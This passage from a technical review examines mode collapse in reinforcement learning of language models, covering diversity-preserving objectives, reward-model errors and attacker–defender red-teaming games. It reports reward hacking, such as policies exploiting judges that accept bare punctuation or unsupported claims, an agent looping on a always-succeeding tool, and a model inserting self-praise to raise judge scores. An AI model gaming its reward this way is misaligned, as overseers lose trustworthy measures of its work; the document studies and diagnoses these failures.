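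The method needs an extra round of sampling before training, but no reference model in memory during training. Its gains can't be attributed to forward KL alone, because the method also changes which problems carry a penalty. It stores one answer per easy problem, so it can preserve different solutions across problems more directly than within a single problem.

### Matching a reward-weighted distribution

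Another approach is to choose a spread-out distribution and train the policy to match it. *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction* (2016) defines a target distribution proportional to exp(*R*(*y*) / τ), where *R*(*y*) is the reward for output *y* and a larger τ spreads the target more widely. Maximising reward with an entropy bonus minimises the reverse KL divergence to this target. Ordinary training on correct examples minimises the forward KL divergence to the target's limit as τ approaches 0, which puts all the probability on the correct example.

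Forward KL to such a target needs samples from the target, which developers do not have. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, avoid this by matching the policy to the target only within each group of sampled answers. Their method, Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO), gives answer *i* a target share of exp(*r*_i / α) / Σ exp(*r*_j / α), where the sum runs over the group. It computes the policy's share in the same way from the answer's average log-probability per token, then adds λ times the mean squared difference between the two shares to the GRPO loss. They use squared error instead of forward KL because the KL gradient can become very large when a share is near zero.

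The best values of α were between 0.8 and 1.2, so the target only mildly favours answers with higher rewards. For three answers with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0, α = 1 gives shares of 44%, 40% and 16%. This wide spread leaves the wrong answer with 16%, which the GRPO part of the loss has to counteract.

Li, Li and colleagues tested DMPO on ten kinds of optimisation problem, such as finding a short route through many cities. They scored each valid solution by its quality relative to a conventional solver's, and gave invalid solutions 0. On text problems, DMPO averaged 43.9% and GRPO averaged 40.1%. On problems presented as images, DMPO averaged 43.1% and GRPO 38.4%. DMPO's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 44.5%, compared with 42.5% for GRPO. Matching without the GRPO loss scored 38.5% on the image problems, so the gain came from combining matching with the GRPO loss.

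These are useful improvements in quality, but scores of single answers are weak evidence about diversity. DMPO also averages log-probabilities over tokens, which hides large differences in how often the policy produces each answer. If two 200-token answers have average log-probabilities of −0.30 and −0.31, their shares in DMPO's calculation are almost equal, but the policy produces the first about seven times as often.

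When developers know what share of outputs each outcome should have, they can count how often each one occurs and reward the policy for matching the target shares. *MaD-RL* (2026) derives such rewards from forward KL, reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence. Forward KL becomes infinite if the policy never produces an outcome that the target includes, and reverse KL becomes infinite if the policy produces an outcome that the target excludes. Smoothing the target avoids the second problem. This method might suit an attacker with a fixed list of attack types, but it would not suit a task-setter that has to invent new kinds of problem.

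### Inverse probability scaling

Based on their diagnosis, Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the probability of its outcome. The scaled reward is *r*(*o*) / max(*p̂*(*o*), ε), where *p̂*(*o*) is the outcome's share of the sampled group and ε prevents huge rewards for very rare outcomes.

If six of eight answers use A, two use B and all are correct, ordinary GRPO provides no learning signal because all the rewards are equal. With scaling, each A answer gets a reward of 1/0.75, or 1.33, and each B answer gets 1/0.25, or 4. The average is 2, so each A answer has an advantage of −0.67 and each B answer has an advantage of +2. The policy moves towards B until A and B are equally common, when every scaled reward is 2 and every advantage is zero.

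In the idealised case, training converges to the point where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. Two outcomes with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 therefore end at 53% and 47%, however uneven they were at the start. This can leave too much probability on mediocre outcomes. If one outcome earns 1 and a hundred others earn 0.1 each, the best one gets only 9% of the probability.

The strongest evidence comes from HypoSpace, a benchmark in which a model proposes explanations that fit some observations. The full list of valid explanations is known, so Sinha and colleagues could measure diversity directly, as the share of the list that each policy found. Scaling raised the average share over five runs from 16.0% with GRPO to 43.9% for causal graphs, from 31.6% to 90.0% for three-dimensional block structures, and from 9.5% to 60.7% for Boolean programs.

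The drug-design results are harder to judge. On one task the number of unique high-scoring molecules rose from 5,695 to 7,371. On the other it rose from 1 to 1,478, but a baseline that finds only one has probably failed for some other reason. GX-Chen and colleagues adapted the same scoring functions, and in their tests the same baseline found its first hundred good molecules after about 1,400 scorings.

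Scaling adds almost no computation when a program can identify outcomes. For attack prompts or essays, the scaled rewards depend on the classifier that sorts them into modes. The estimated shares are also rough when groups are small. On the causal task, recovery was 17.6% with groups of four and as high as 43.9% with groups of sixteen, but never exceeded 35.3% with groups of thirty-two. Sinha and colleagues add that the method does not directly suit algorithms that use a learned network to predict rewards.

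Dividing by a small share also magnifies scoring errors. If one answer in eight is wrong and the scorer misses the error, that answer receives a reward of about 8 instead of 1 when ε is small. The next section covers how reward errors affect the results of these formulas.

### Diversity lost before reinforcement learning

The KL formulas multiply by the reference model's probabilities, so a narrow starting model leads to a narrow optimum. MARA, DMPO and inverse probability scaling can correct an imbalance only between outcomes that the policy samples. A mode with a probability of 0.1% is missing from about 98% of groups of sixteen samples, and it gets no extra reward from those groups.

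Much of the narrowing can happen before reinforcement learning starts. Karouzos and colleagues traced it through three versions of Olmo 3 that share a base model. The Think and Instruct versions first go through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example responses. Next comes direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and then reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero version goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The changes below are in mean embedding distance, as percentages of the base model's value, averaged over 15 tasks:

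| Version | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by just two teacher models, and lost most of its diversity at that stage. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model, and a second round of fine-tuning on a wider mix of sources restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity. Karouzos and colleagues therefore advise against using only one or two teachers when varied outputs matter. This is plausible, but they compared existing models rather than varying only the number of teachers.

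Making the trained Think models skip their written reasoning lowered their accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 18 percentage points without making their answers more varied. The lost variety also reduced the benefit of repeated attempts. Taking the most common of sixteen answers raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy by 24 points, but Think's by only 0.4.

RL-Zero models, which skip the early stages, kept 93% of the base model's diversity but solved only 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. Some of their extra variety therefore comes from wrong answers. Diversity also varied with the type of reward. RL-Zero models kept 99% of the base model's diversity when rewarded for following instructions, but 88% when rewarded for code that passed tests.

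Reinforcement learning also reduced diversity much more on some tasks than the averages suggest. On GSM8K, the Instruct version lost 37% of the base model's diversity at that stage. Anyone who wants to know whether a game caused a collapse should therefore measure the starting model's diversity first. If two players start from the same narrow checkpoint, both inherit its gaps.

### What changes when the opponent learns

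All the experiments in this section trained one policy against a fixed source of reward, so they do not show whether MARA, forward KL, DMPO or inverse probability scaling keeps outputs varied when an opponent is also learning. The closed-form optimum still describes a player's best policy against a fixed opponent, with *R* as the expected payoff, but each update to the opponent changes the payoffs and moves the optimum. A later section covers penalties on both players, which can limit this movement.

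Some of the remedies need adjustment before they can be used in a game. Inverse probability scaling assumes that rewards are never negative, but payoffs in a zero-sum game often are. Adding a constant to make all rewards positive changes the target shares. If two attacks earn 0.6 and 0.2, their target shares are 75% and 25%, but after adding 1 to both rewards the shares become 57% and 43%. The stored answers in Li, Zhou and colleagues' method can also go out of date, because an attack that worked against the starting defender may fail against a later one.

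An even spread may also be the wrong goal. At a Nash equilibrium, all the moves a player uses earn the same expected payoff, but the player may need to use them unequally. Suppose an attacker's equilibrium strategy uses one trick 70% of the time and another 30%. Since both earn the same, MARA and inverse probability scaling would push the attacker towards 50:50, and the defender could then gain by preparing more for the second trick.

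## How errors in the reward model turn into mode collapse

The last section assumed that the reward was correct, but reward models and judges make mistakes, and training responds to mistaken rewards exactly as it does to correct ones. If one kind of output scores too highly, the optimal policy shifts towards it, sometimes so far that nearly all outputs come from a single bad mode.

The reward for an output *y* is *R*(*y*) = *T*(*y*) + *E*(*y*), where *T* is the output's true quality and *E* is the scoring error. Under a KL penalty of strength *b*, the optimal probability of *y* is proportional to *p*_ref(*y*) exp(*T*(*y*) / *b*) exp(*E*(*y*) / *b*). An error that is the same for every output cancels out, so only differences in error between outputs change the policy.

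### A rare output that scores too high

Suppose all outputs are equally good and the reward model scores all but one of them correctly. It overscores that one by 1.0, and the reference model produces it once in 10,000 responses. With *p* for this reference probability, the output's share at the optimum is

*p* exp(*E*/*b*) / (1 − *p* + *p* exp(*E*/*b*)).

If *b* is 0.1, the exponential factor is exp(10), or about 22,000, and the output takes 69% of the probability. A policy that began with fifty equally common modes would drop to about six effective modes, with no gain in quality.

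Doubling *b* reduces the share to about 1.5%, and so does halving the error, because the formula contains only the ratio *E*/*b*. The two remedies have different side effects, though. The last column below shows how much more probable an output becomes, relative to its alternatives, if it really is better by 0.2:

| *b* | Error | Share of the overscored output | Factor for a real gain of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
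| 0.1 | 1.0 | 69% | 7.4 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.5% | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.5% | 7.4 |

Halving the error in the reward model halves the error's effect on the policy, as doubling *b* would, but without also halving the effect of the true reward.

Rarity does little to stop an overscored output from dominating. The output reaches half of the probability when *E*/*b*, the error divided by the penalty strength, is about ln(1/*p*), where *p* is the output's initial frequency. That value is 9.2 for a frequency of one in 10,000 and 13.8 for one in a million, so an output a hundred times rarer needs an error only 1.5 times as large. At the common penalty strength of 0.001, an error of 0.01 has the same effect as an error of 1.0 at a strength of 0.1.

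The measured KL divergence may not give much warning either. The move from one in 10,000 to 69% adds about 5.7 to the divergence, which is less than 0.03 per token in a 200-token response.

Errors can also remove good modes. If two methods are equally common and equally good, but a judge scores one of them 0.3 too low, that method's share of outputs falls from 50% to 5% at *b* = 0.1. The outputs are all still good, so nobody reading samples would notice anything wrong.

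### Where the errors come from

A reward model learns from a limited number of examples, then scores outputs that were not among them. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) explain in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length, so no training set covers more than a tiny part of them. Training the policy then moves its outputs further from the reward model's examples. A reward model can therefore be accurate on the starting policy's outputs but inaccurate on those of the policy it helped to train.

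Some errors come from the labels. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), annotators who are short of time may judge by superficial features, and a forced choice can produce a rating even when the annotator has no preference.

A more systematic error is *typicality bias*, the annotators' preference for familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Zhang and colleagues that annotators tend to favour responses to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because a reward model that predicts the annotators' choices perfectly also reproduces this preference.

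A simple model shows what this does to variety. Suppose the bias adds *a* ln *p*_ref(*y*) to the reward. Substituting this into the formula for the optimum gives a probability proportional to

*p*_ref(*y*)^(1 + *a*/*b*) exp(*T*(*y*) / *b*).

If two equally good answers start at 90% and 10%, a correct reward would preserve that split. When *a* equals *b*, the exponent is 2, so the ratio between the answers rises from 9 to 81 and the rarer answer falls to 1.2%. When *b* is a fifth of *a*, the exponent is 6 and the ratio exceeds 500,000.

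Not all stock output comes from rewards. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites the typicality explanation, but also a study by Hamilton and Mimno that traced one recurring story pattern to 3,053 stories in an open model's post-training data.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) lists earlier studies that found biases in model judges. The judges preferred longer answers and text that was easy for them to predict, whoever had written it. They also favoured models related to them by training data or lineage, which is a concern in self-play when the judge and the players share a base model. A bias towards familiar text removes modes because it favours some methods over others, but a bias towards length need not, since a policy can pad every method equally.

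The evidence on confidence is less direct. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, gave judges "answers" that claimed to be correct but contained no mathematics. A small mathematics model acting as judge accepted one confident assertion on 61% of problems and another, which promised a proof without giving one, on about 90%. This shows that a judge can accept a confident assertion in place of an answer, but it doesn't show how much a confident tone raises the score of a real answer.

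Newer and larger judges are not always safer. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted a single punctuation mark as a correct answer on 84.7% of problems. Qwen3.8-27B, from the same year, accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 1.5% of problems.

### How optimisation finds an error

Reinforcement learning can exploit a reward model's errors without any information about them, because favouring high-scoring outputs also favours errors that raise the score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. If the scores of eight equally good outputs contain independent, normally distributed errors, the top score is too high by 1.4 standard deviations on average. With a thousand outputs, it is too high by 3.2.

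But a policy gets no reward for an output it never samples, so how soon it finds an error depends on how often it samples the affected outputs as well as on the size of the error. To predict which errors a policy will exploit first, Lyu and colleagues multiplied three numbers for each pattern that a judge wrongly accepts: the rate at which the starting policy produces the pattern, the rate at which the judge accepts it, and the number of responses in each training step (256). The product, which they call *exposure*, is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step. A pattern that makes up 4% of outputs and passes 60% of the time has an exposure of 6.1. One that makes up only 0.3% of outputs but passes 90% of the time has an exposure of 0.7. The policy should therefore exploit the first pattern sooner, even though the judge accepts it less often.

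To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with GRPO, using a judge's verdict as the only reward and no KL penalty. The patterns were too rare in the starting policy for a short experiment, so in most runs they first fine-tuned the model on data with each pattern planted in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of examples. The policy began exploiting the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6.

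Reward errors led to mode collapse because a pattern that exploited them crowded out the others once it took over, so each run with exploitation produced only one or two dominant patterns. In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often later displaced the dominant one or began to spread alongside it. This can happen because an exploit that fills most of a group earns only about the average reward, so one that passes more often can still gain on it.

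The same experiments show why the 69% in the calculation may be a poor forecast for a short run. Before any patterns were planted, only 19 of 174,760 responses matched one of the 14 patterns. That is about one in 9,200, close to the rarity assumed above, and at that rate a run of 300 steps would contain about eight such responses. The winning patterns needed between 234 and 804 rewarded responses before they took hold. Accordingly, none of the three control runs without planted patterns showed any exploitation in 300 steps, even though they were trained without a penalty. The optimum predicts the outcome better when training is long, or when the error concerns something the policy already does fairly often.

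Problem difficulty also affects whether the policy exploits the judge. In a group of eight responses of which a share *q* passes, GRPO gives each passing response an advantage of √(7(1 − *q*) / (8*q*)). Early in training, vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of responses on hard problems, which gives an advantage of nearly 2, and about 64% on easy problems, which gives an advantage of 0.7. In 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs, the policy exploited the judge on hard problems but not on easy ones, and no pair showed the reverse. The hard and easy problems also came from different sources in different proportions, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap. If difficulty explains most of it, games carry an extra risk, because a task-setter that keeps raising the difficulty also keeps the solver on problems where a successful exploit earns the largest advantage.

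### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave the standard picture of reward errors in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model to label the training data for smaller "proxy" reward models. As optimisation against a proxy continued, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. For *best-of-n* sampling, which draws *n* responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, they fitted the gold score's gain with *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. This curve peaks at *d* = α / (2β). Larger policies gained less from the optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at about the same divergence. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that direct preference optimisation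 shows a similar decline, even though it trains no separate reward model.

Khalaf and colleagues set out to prove that the rise and fall is inevitable. Their theorem is that, for best-of-*n* and for the optimum under a KL penalty, true quality either keeps moving in one direction as optimisation gets stronger or turns exactly once. They state it for any bounded measure of quality, which is too general. Suppose proxy scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and only outputs scoring between 0.5 and 0.6 or between 0.99 and 0.999 are good. Best-of-*n* then returns a good output 13% of the time with *n* = 2, 8% with *n* = 7, 54% with *n* = 100 and 37% with *n* = 1,000, so quality turns more than once. It is still reasonable to expect a single peak when quality drops off only among the very highest scores, but one dip in a quality curve doesn't prove that the peak has passed.

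The amount of preference data also limits optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(ln *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. Once *K* reaches about ln *M*, further optimisation can't increase the achievable gain and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. They trained proxy reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a model with 70 billion parameters, and the best gold scores followed √ln *M* closely. Over that 500-fold range, √ln *M* grows by only 40%, so adding more comparisons of the same kind raises the limit slowly. Their experiments selected or reweighted sampled responses rather than training a policy, so the rule is untested in reinforcement learning, including in games.

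A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set may be a poor guide to whether it is safe to train against. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories using preferences from judges of various sizes, and rated the results with a fixed 32-billion-parameter evaluator. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed set of human stories than judges that gave only a verdict. But the verdict-only judges produced policies with higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons.

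In one run with a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, the policy's rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. Before its own training, the same judge was 60% accurate rather than 83%, and the policy trained against that version had a rating of 542 at the same step. The evaluator was itself a verdict-only model and may share errors with judges of that kind, which weakens the comparison. A limited follow-up with a different evaluator was inconclusive. The fall from 803 to 501 still shows that a policy can get worse when trained against an accurate judge.

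Because all these curves plot quality, they leave open whether a policy past its peak produces one bad kind of output or many.

### Two failed runs

In *Learning to Present*, Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to make business presentations, using 14 tools for research, writing and checking. The policy collapsed almost completely. Each action earned the resulting change in the presentation's quality score, plus 0.01 if the tool reported success. One tool, which reviewed the slides, reported success even when there were no slides. The error was in a hand-written rule, but it had the same effect as an error in a reward model.

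After 200 training steps, the agent completed 46 of 48 test presentations, with an average quality of 0.72 out of 1. After 300, it took two useful actions and then called the review tool for the remaining 33 turns. After 1,000, it called the review tool on all 35 turns and made no slides. The average training reward rose throughout the decline, from −0.59 shortly after step 200 to about −0.1 after step 500. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam took the varied rewards at step 300 for a sign of healthy diversity until they looked at what the agent was doing.

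They blame the bonus, the lack of a KL penalty and the use of only two samples per group. With two samples, GRPO's normalisation makes a reward gap of 0.01 push the policy as hard as a gap of 1. They did not vary these causes one at a time, so it is unclear from the run which mattered most.

Risk seems to have mattered more than the size of the bonus. Thirty-five reviews earned 0.35, whereas a typical finished presentation would have earned about 1.0 under the same formula (0.72 for quality, 0.22 for about 22 successful actions and 0.1 for finishing). The loop was therefore not the best policy even under the flawed reward. But during training, a failed tool call carried a penalty of 1.0 and unreadable output a penalty of 2.0, while reviewing never failed. The policy converged on this safe action and then stopped sampling better ones.

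The second case is milder. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, trained a model to predict what a computer system would return after an agent's action, such as the output of a terminal command. A judge scored each prediction on five qualities, including factual accuracy and realism. The model learned to insert claims that the operation had succeeded with every field correct, and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Its scores rose without its predictions becoming more faithful.

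The Qwen Team used three countermeasures:

- A program checked some of the predictions against a known result, and its verdicts made up a tenth of the reward mix.
- The judge's instructions marked which parts of an output had only one possible value. The judge scored those parts by exact match, so praise there earned nothing.
- A filter passed only the predicted output to the judge and removed the model's reasoning.

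*Qwen-AgentWorld* treats the self-praise as reward hacking and gives no diversity figure for it, so it's unclear whether the predictions also became more alike. Training did collapse quickly in the same project, but this was because many training samples came from the same interaction and shared a long opening. Using one sample per interaction solved the problem. Finding a reward exploit in a run therefore doesn't prove that the exploit caused a collapse.

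### Telling a reward error from a narrowing objective

When outputs narrow and the reward rises, the cause could be an objective that favours narrow policies even with a correct reward, or it could be a scoring error. To separate them, someone has to check the judge on the policy's current outputs:

1. At each checkpoint, sample outputs on the held-out prompts already used for counting modes.
2. Record the training judge's verdict on each output.
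3. Have an independent grader mark each output right or wrong. The grader can be an answer key, a slower verifier or a person, but its marks must never enter the reward.
4. Count the right answers that the judge accepted (*A*) and rejected (*B*), and the wrong answers that it accepted (*C*) and rejected (*D*).

The *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) summarises how well the judge still tells right from wrong:

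MCC = (*AD* − *BC*) / √((*A* + *B*)(*C* + *D*)(*A* + *C*)(*B* + *D*)).

It is 1 if the judge is always right, 0 if its verdicts are unrelated to the truth and −1 if it is always wrong. Suppose a hundred outputs give these counts early and late in training:

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 40 | 38 |
| Right, rejected | 10 | 2 |
| Wrong, accepted | 10 | 50 |
| Wrong, rejected | 40 | 10 |
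| Average reward | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Policy's accuracy | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| MCC | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Share of wrong answers accepted | 20% | 83% |

The policy has become less accurate and the judge now accepts most of its wrong answers, although a reader would infer great progress from the reward curve alone. If the reward had been correct and a narrowing objective had caused the collapse, the number of modes would have fallen, but accuracy would have held steady or improved and the judge's error rates would not have changed.

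Counting the four cases separately for each large mode can show whether the scoring error led to the collapse. If the 50 wrong answers that passed all use the same trick, and that trick is the mode that has grown, the scoring error explains the concentration. If they contain many different kinds of mistake, the judge still needs correcting, but something else probably narrowed the policy.

MCC should not be read alone, because it also depends on how often the policy is right. A judge that always accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones has an MCC of 0.60 when half of the policy's answers are right, but only 0.31 when 95% are. The share of wrong answers accepted is 20% in both cases, so it should be logged next to MCC. If the policy collapses completely onto an exploit that always passes, *A*, *B* and *D* are all zero and MCC is undefined, but the four counts make the collapse obvious.

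Lyu and colleagues used a simpler alarm of the same kind. Every ten steps, a hidden checker compared 200 outputs with the answer key. For each pattern, they measured the share of outputs that showed it and passed despite being wrong. They counted the pattern as exploited when this share was at least five percentage points above its starting level in two consecutive checks. In a blind audit, the checker agreed with human marking on 195 of 200 responses.

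Tasks without an answer key are harder to test, since the grader may share the judge's biases. A model from another family makes a better grader than a larger version of the judge, and people should mark at least a sample. The test can miss typicality bias altogether. If the policy drops rare good answers in favour of common good ones, accuracy stays the same and no wrong answer passes. Researchers can catch this by comparing the reward model's raw scores for common and rare modes among outputs that the independent grader rates equally good. If the rare ones consistently score lower, the reward model is narrowing the policy even though every answer it rewards is right.

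## Choosing the opponents

In a game, a policy's reward depends on its opponent as well as on the reward model. The same attack can earn 1 against one defender and 0 against another, so developers can change what a policy learns by changing its opponent. The opponent can be a static model, a separate model that learns, the policy itself in the other role, or a population of models.

### Static opponents

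The best move against an opponent that never changes may be useless against other opponents. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained a model to attack its other models. When the researchers updated only the attacker, it did well mainly against the defender it had trained with and was more likely to collapse onto a few strategies. The paper gives no figures for this comparison.

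Defenders also gain less from training against static attackers than against attackers that learn. Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against a frozen model with a prompt, a frozen model that could test and refine its attacks, and an attacker that learned. The defenders that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and were the most robust on held-out tests. Liu and colleagues report a similar result for self-play. On WildJailbreak, a benchmark of disguised harmful requests, their defender was 65.5% more robust than one trained against static attackers. A learning attacker also becomes stronger, so neither result shows that more varied attacks caused the improvement.

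### A separate model that learns

A learning defender can push an attacker to vary its attacks, because an attack stops earning reward once the defender resists it. But the defender has to learn fast enough. Suppose one attack succeeds 80% of the time and another 50%. If the defender cuts the first attack's success rate to 40% before the attacker's next update, the second becomes the better choice. If the rate only falls to 70%, the first attack still earns more reward. Even a fast defender may only move the attacker from one mode to the next, so that its attacks vary over time but not at any one checkpoint.

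Attackers have also collapsed against defenders that learn. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained attackers of 7 and 14 billion parameters against a separate 7-billion-parameter defender, updating the two alternately with GRPO. The attacks tended to become less varied, and two recent techniques for preventing GRPO from reducing entropy did not solve the problem. The defenders still reached competitive scores on safety benchmarks, but Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that these defenders may be less robust to unfamiliar attacks. The researchers had first trained the attackers against a frozen defender to keep the learning defender from dominating, so some of the narrowing may have happened before the defender began to learn.

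Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the decline in more detail, using Qwen2.5-14B as the attacker and the smaller Phi-4-mini as the defender. Each round of training went as follows:

1. The attacker writes 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests. The defender answers them, and a classifier decides which attacks succeeded.
2. GRPO updates the attacker, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.
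3. The updated attacker repeats steps 1 and 2.
4. The defender trains once with direct preference optimisation on at most 64 successful attacks, learning to prefer a short refusal. It also trains on up to 32 harmless requests that it should keep answering.

After each attacker update, Tava sampled eight attacks for each of 26 other requests and computed the mean embedding distance between attacks on the same request. After twelve rounds, this distance was 37% to 39% lower than the untrained attacker's in all three runs. The share of requests on which the first attack beat the original defender rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%.

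In two of the runs, the distance rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting value before falling, so checking only the early updates would have suggested that training made the attacker more varied. The attacks also grew longer, and longer texts tended to lie closer together in the embedding even before training. Comparing only attacks of similar length reduced the loss of diversity to between 28% and 32%.

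The runs look less alike when Tava sorts the successful attacks into seven families. In the first run, a single family made up 79% of successes at the last update, and the effective number of families over the last four updates was only about 2. In the third run, the largest family had 32%, and the effective number stayed at about 3.5 or more throughout. Yet the two runs had lost nearly the same share of embedding distance. The distance alone would not have revealed that one of them had a dominant mode. (A program assigned the families by embedding similarity, and nobody checked the labels by hand.)

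The defender may have learned too slowly. Across the runs, the attacker's median success rate against the current defender rose from 4% in the first three updates to 40% in the last three. By then an attacker could produce hundreds of successful attacks in one batch, while the defender trained on at most 64 per round. The same attacks kept working, so training put little pressure on the attacker to vary them. But Tava did not run the same attacker against a frozen defender, so the experiment cannot show whether the learning defender slowed the collapse, sped it up or made no difference.

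### One model in both roles

Liu and colleagues reported in June 2025 that self-play produced attacks 21.8% more diverse, by an embedding measure, than those from an attacker trained against a static defender. That attacker used similar patterns even for different seed prompts.

This is compatible with the losses that Tava found, because the two studies use different baselines. Self-play can preserve more diversity than training against a static defender and still collapse relative to the untrained attacker. For example, if an untrained attacker has a diversity of 1.00 and training against a static defender reduces it to 0.50, a self-play attacker that is 21.8% more diverse than the statically trained one scores 0.61. It has still lost 39% of its original diversity.

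The comparison also does not isolate the effect of a learning opponent. In self-play, the same weights learn both to attack and to defend, and learning to defend could limit how far the model specialises in one kind of attack.

Liu and colleagues also tested *hidden reasoning*, in which each player writes a private plan before its message and the opponent sees only the message. Attack diversity was 45.3% higher than when the players answered directly. This is a separate comparison, so the two percentages cannot be added together. The players who answered directly also had no plan, so the comparison does not separate the effect of planning from the effect of secrecy. Planning may matter more, because sampling a different plan each time could lead a model to write different attacks even if the opponent could read the plans.

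*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) argues that training the attacker and defender in a single loop, with shared weights, makes the policy more adaptive and its development more stable. Its method also stores past failures, which the model revisits later in training. This gives the defender some of the benefit of facing older attackers without the need to run them.

### The case against shared weights

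*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa et al., 2026) argues that a model playing against itself settles into *self-consistency*. The model learns to attack and defend in ways that suit each other, and the attacker stops putting real pressure on the defender.

Their argument concerns the direction of the updates. Let *d* be the direction in which the weights move to improve the defender, and *a* the direction that would improve the attacker. In a zero-sum game with shared weights, a small defender step of size η changes the attacker's expected payoff by about

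−η (*d* · *d*) + η (*a* · *d*).

The first term is ordinary competition, in which the attacker gets less reward because the defender has improved. The second term exists only because the roles share weights, so a training step for the defender also changes how the model attacks. If *a* · *d* is negative, each step that improves the model's defence also makes it a worse attacker.

According to La Malfa and colleagues, training makes an attack less likely when the defender resists it. When an attack succeeds, training reinforces it while also teaching the defender to resist it. They conclude that these updates conflict and leave both roles in a "stagnant middle ground". But two separate models would receive the same rewards, and their updates would push in the same opposing directions. Only the *a* · *d* term is specific to shared weights. The theory does not determine its sign, and learning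 to recognise an attack might even help a model write one.

Developers therefore have to measure the sign, which they can do by computing both gradients at a checkpoint. If *a* · *d* is negative, they can compare its magnitude with *d* · *d*.

La Malfa and colleagues address this by freezing the base model and giving each role its own *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that training can change. The defender's updates then don't change the attacker's adapter, so the second term disappears. *The Attacker in the Mirror* compares this method with Liu and colleagues' fully shared model, using Qwen2.5 at three sizes. Against the untrained base model, attackers with separate adapters succeeded on 35 of 100 requests at 3 billion parameters and 24 at 7 billion, while shared-weight attackers succeeded on 18 and 9.

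Whether separate adapters helped the defender depended on model size. On one set of adversarial prompts, attacks succeeded against the 3-billion-parameter defender 12% of the time with separate adapters and 23% with shared weights. At 14 billion parameters, the rates were 13% and 12%.

The evidence on diversity is weaker than the evidence on strength:

| Model size | Word overlap (Self-BLEU), shared | Word overlap, separate | Embedding similarity, shared | Embedding similarity, separate |
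|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.785 | 0.714 | 0.281 | 0.310 |
| 7 billion | 0.670 | 0.646 | 0.242 | 0.201 |
| 14 billion | 0.547 | 0.500 | 0.206 | 0.210 |

Lower values mean more variety. Separate adapters reduced word overlap at every model size, but the attacks became clearly less similar in meaning only at 7 billion parameters. At 3 billion, they became more similar. The attacks were also about three to four times as long at the two smaller sizes, which can affect word overlap.

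The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of separating the roles, because the shared model trained all its weights while the adapters amounted to only 1% to 3% of the base model. To isolate that effect, researchers would need to compare two adapters with a single shared adapter of similar size. La Malfa and colleagues also saw some runs with adapters collapse into output consisting only of exclamation marks.

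In *Reflections and Fragments*, La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) later trained separate adapters for the attacker and defender on three larger models, in multi-turn games. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, attacks on held-out requests succeeded 17% of the time before training, 29% with the trained attacker and 8% against the trained defender. The main results compare the trained players with the untrained model, so they show that separate adapters can work, but not that they work better than shared weights.

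MAGIC, a method by Wen and colleagues, separates the players further and updates all the weights of each. *The Attacker in the Mirror* describes it as a way to reduce conflicts between the roles' updates. This removes any interference through shared weights but requires training two full models. Bullwinkel and colleagues also used separate players, as did Tava, and their attackers still became narrower, so removing shared weights does not prevent collapse, although sharing them may contribute to it.

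### Solving a game among many players

A population keeps old players in the game instead of overwriting them. Ma and colleagues build their solver on this idea and use it to approach a Nash equilibrium. A solver of this kind works as follows:

1. Start with a few attackers and defenders.
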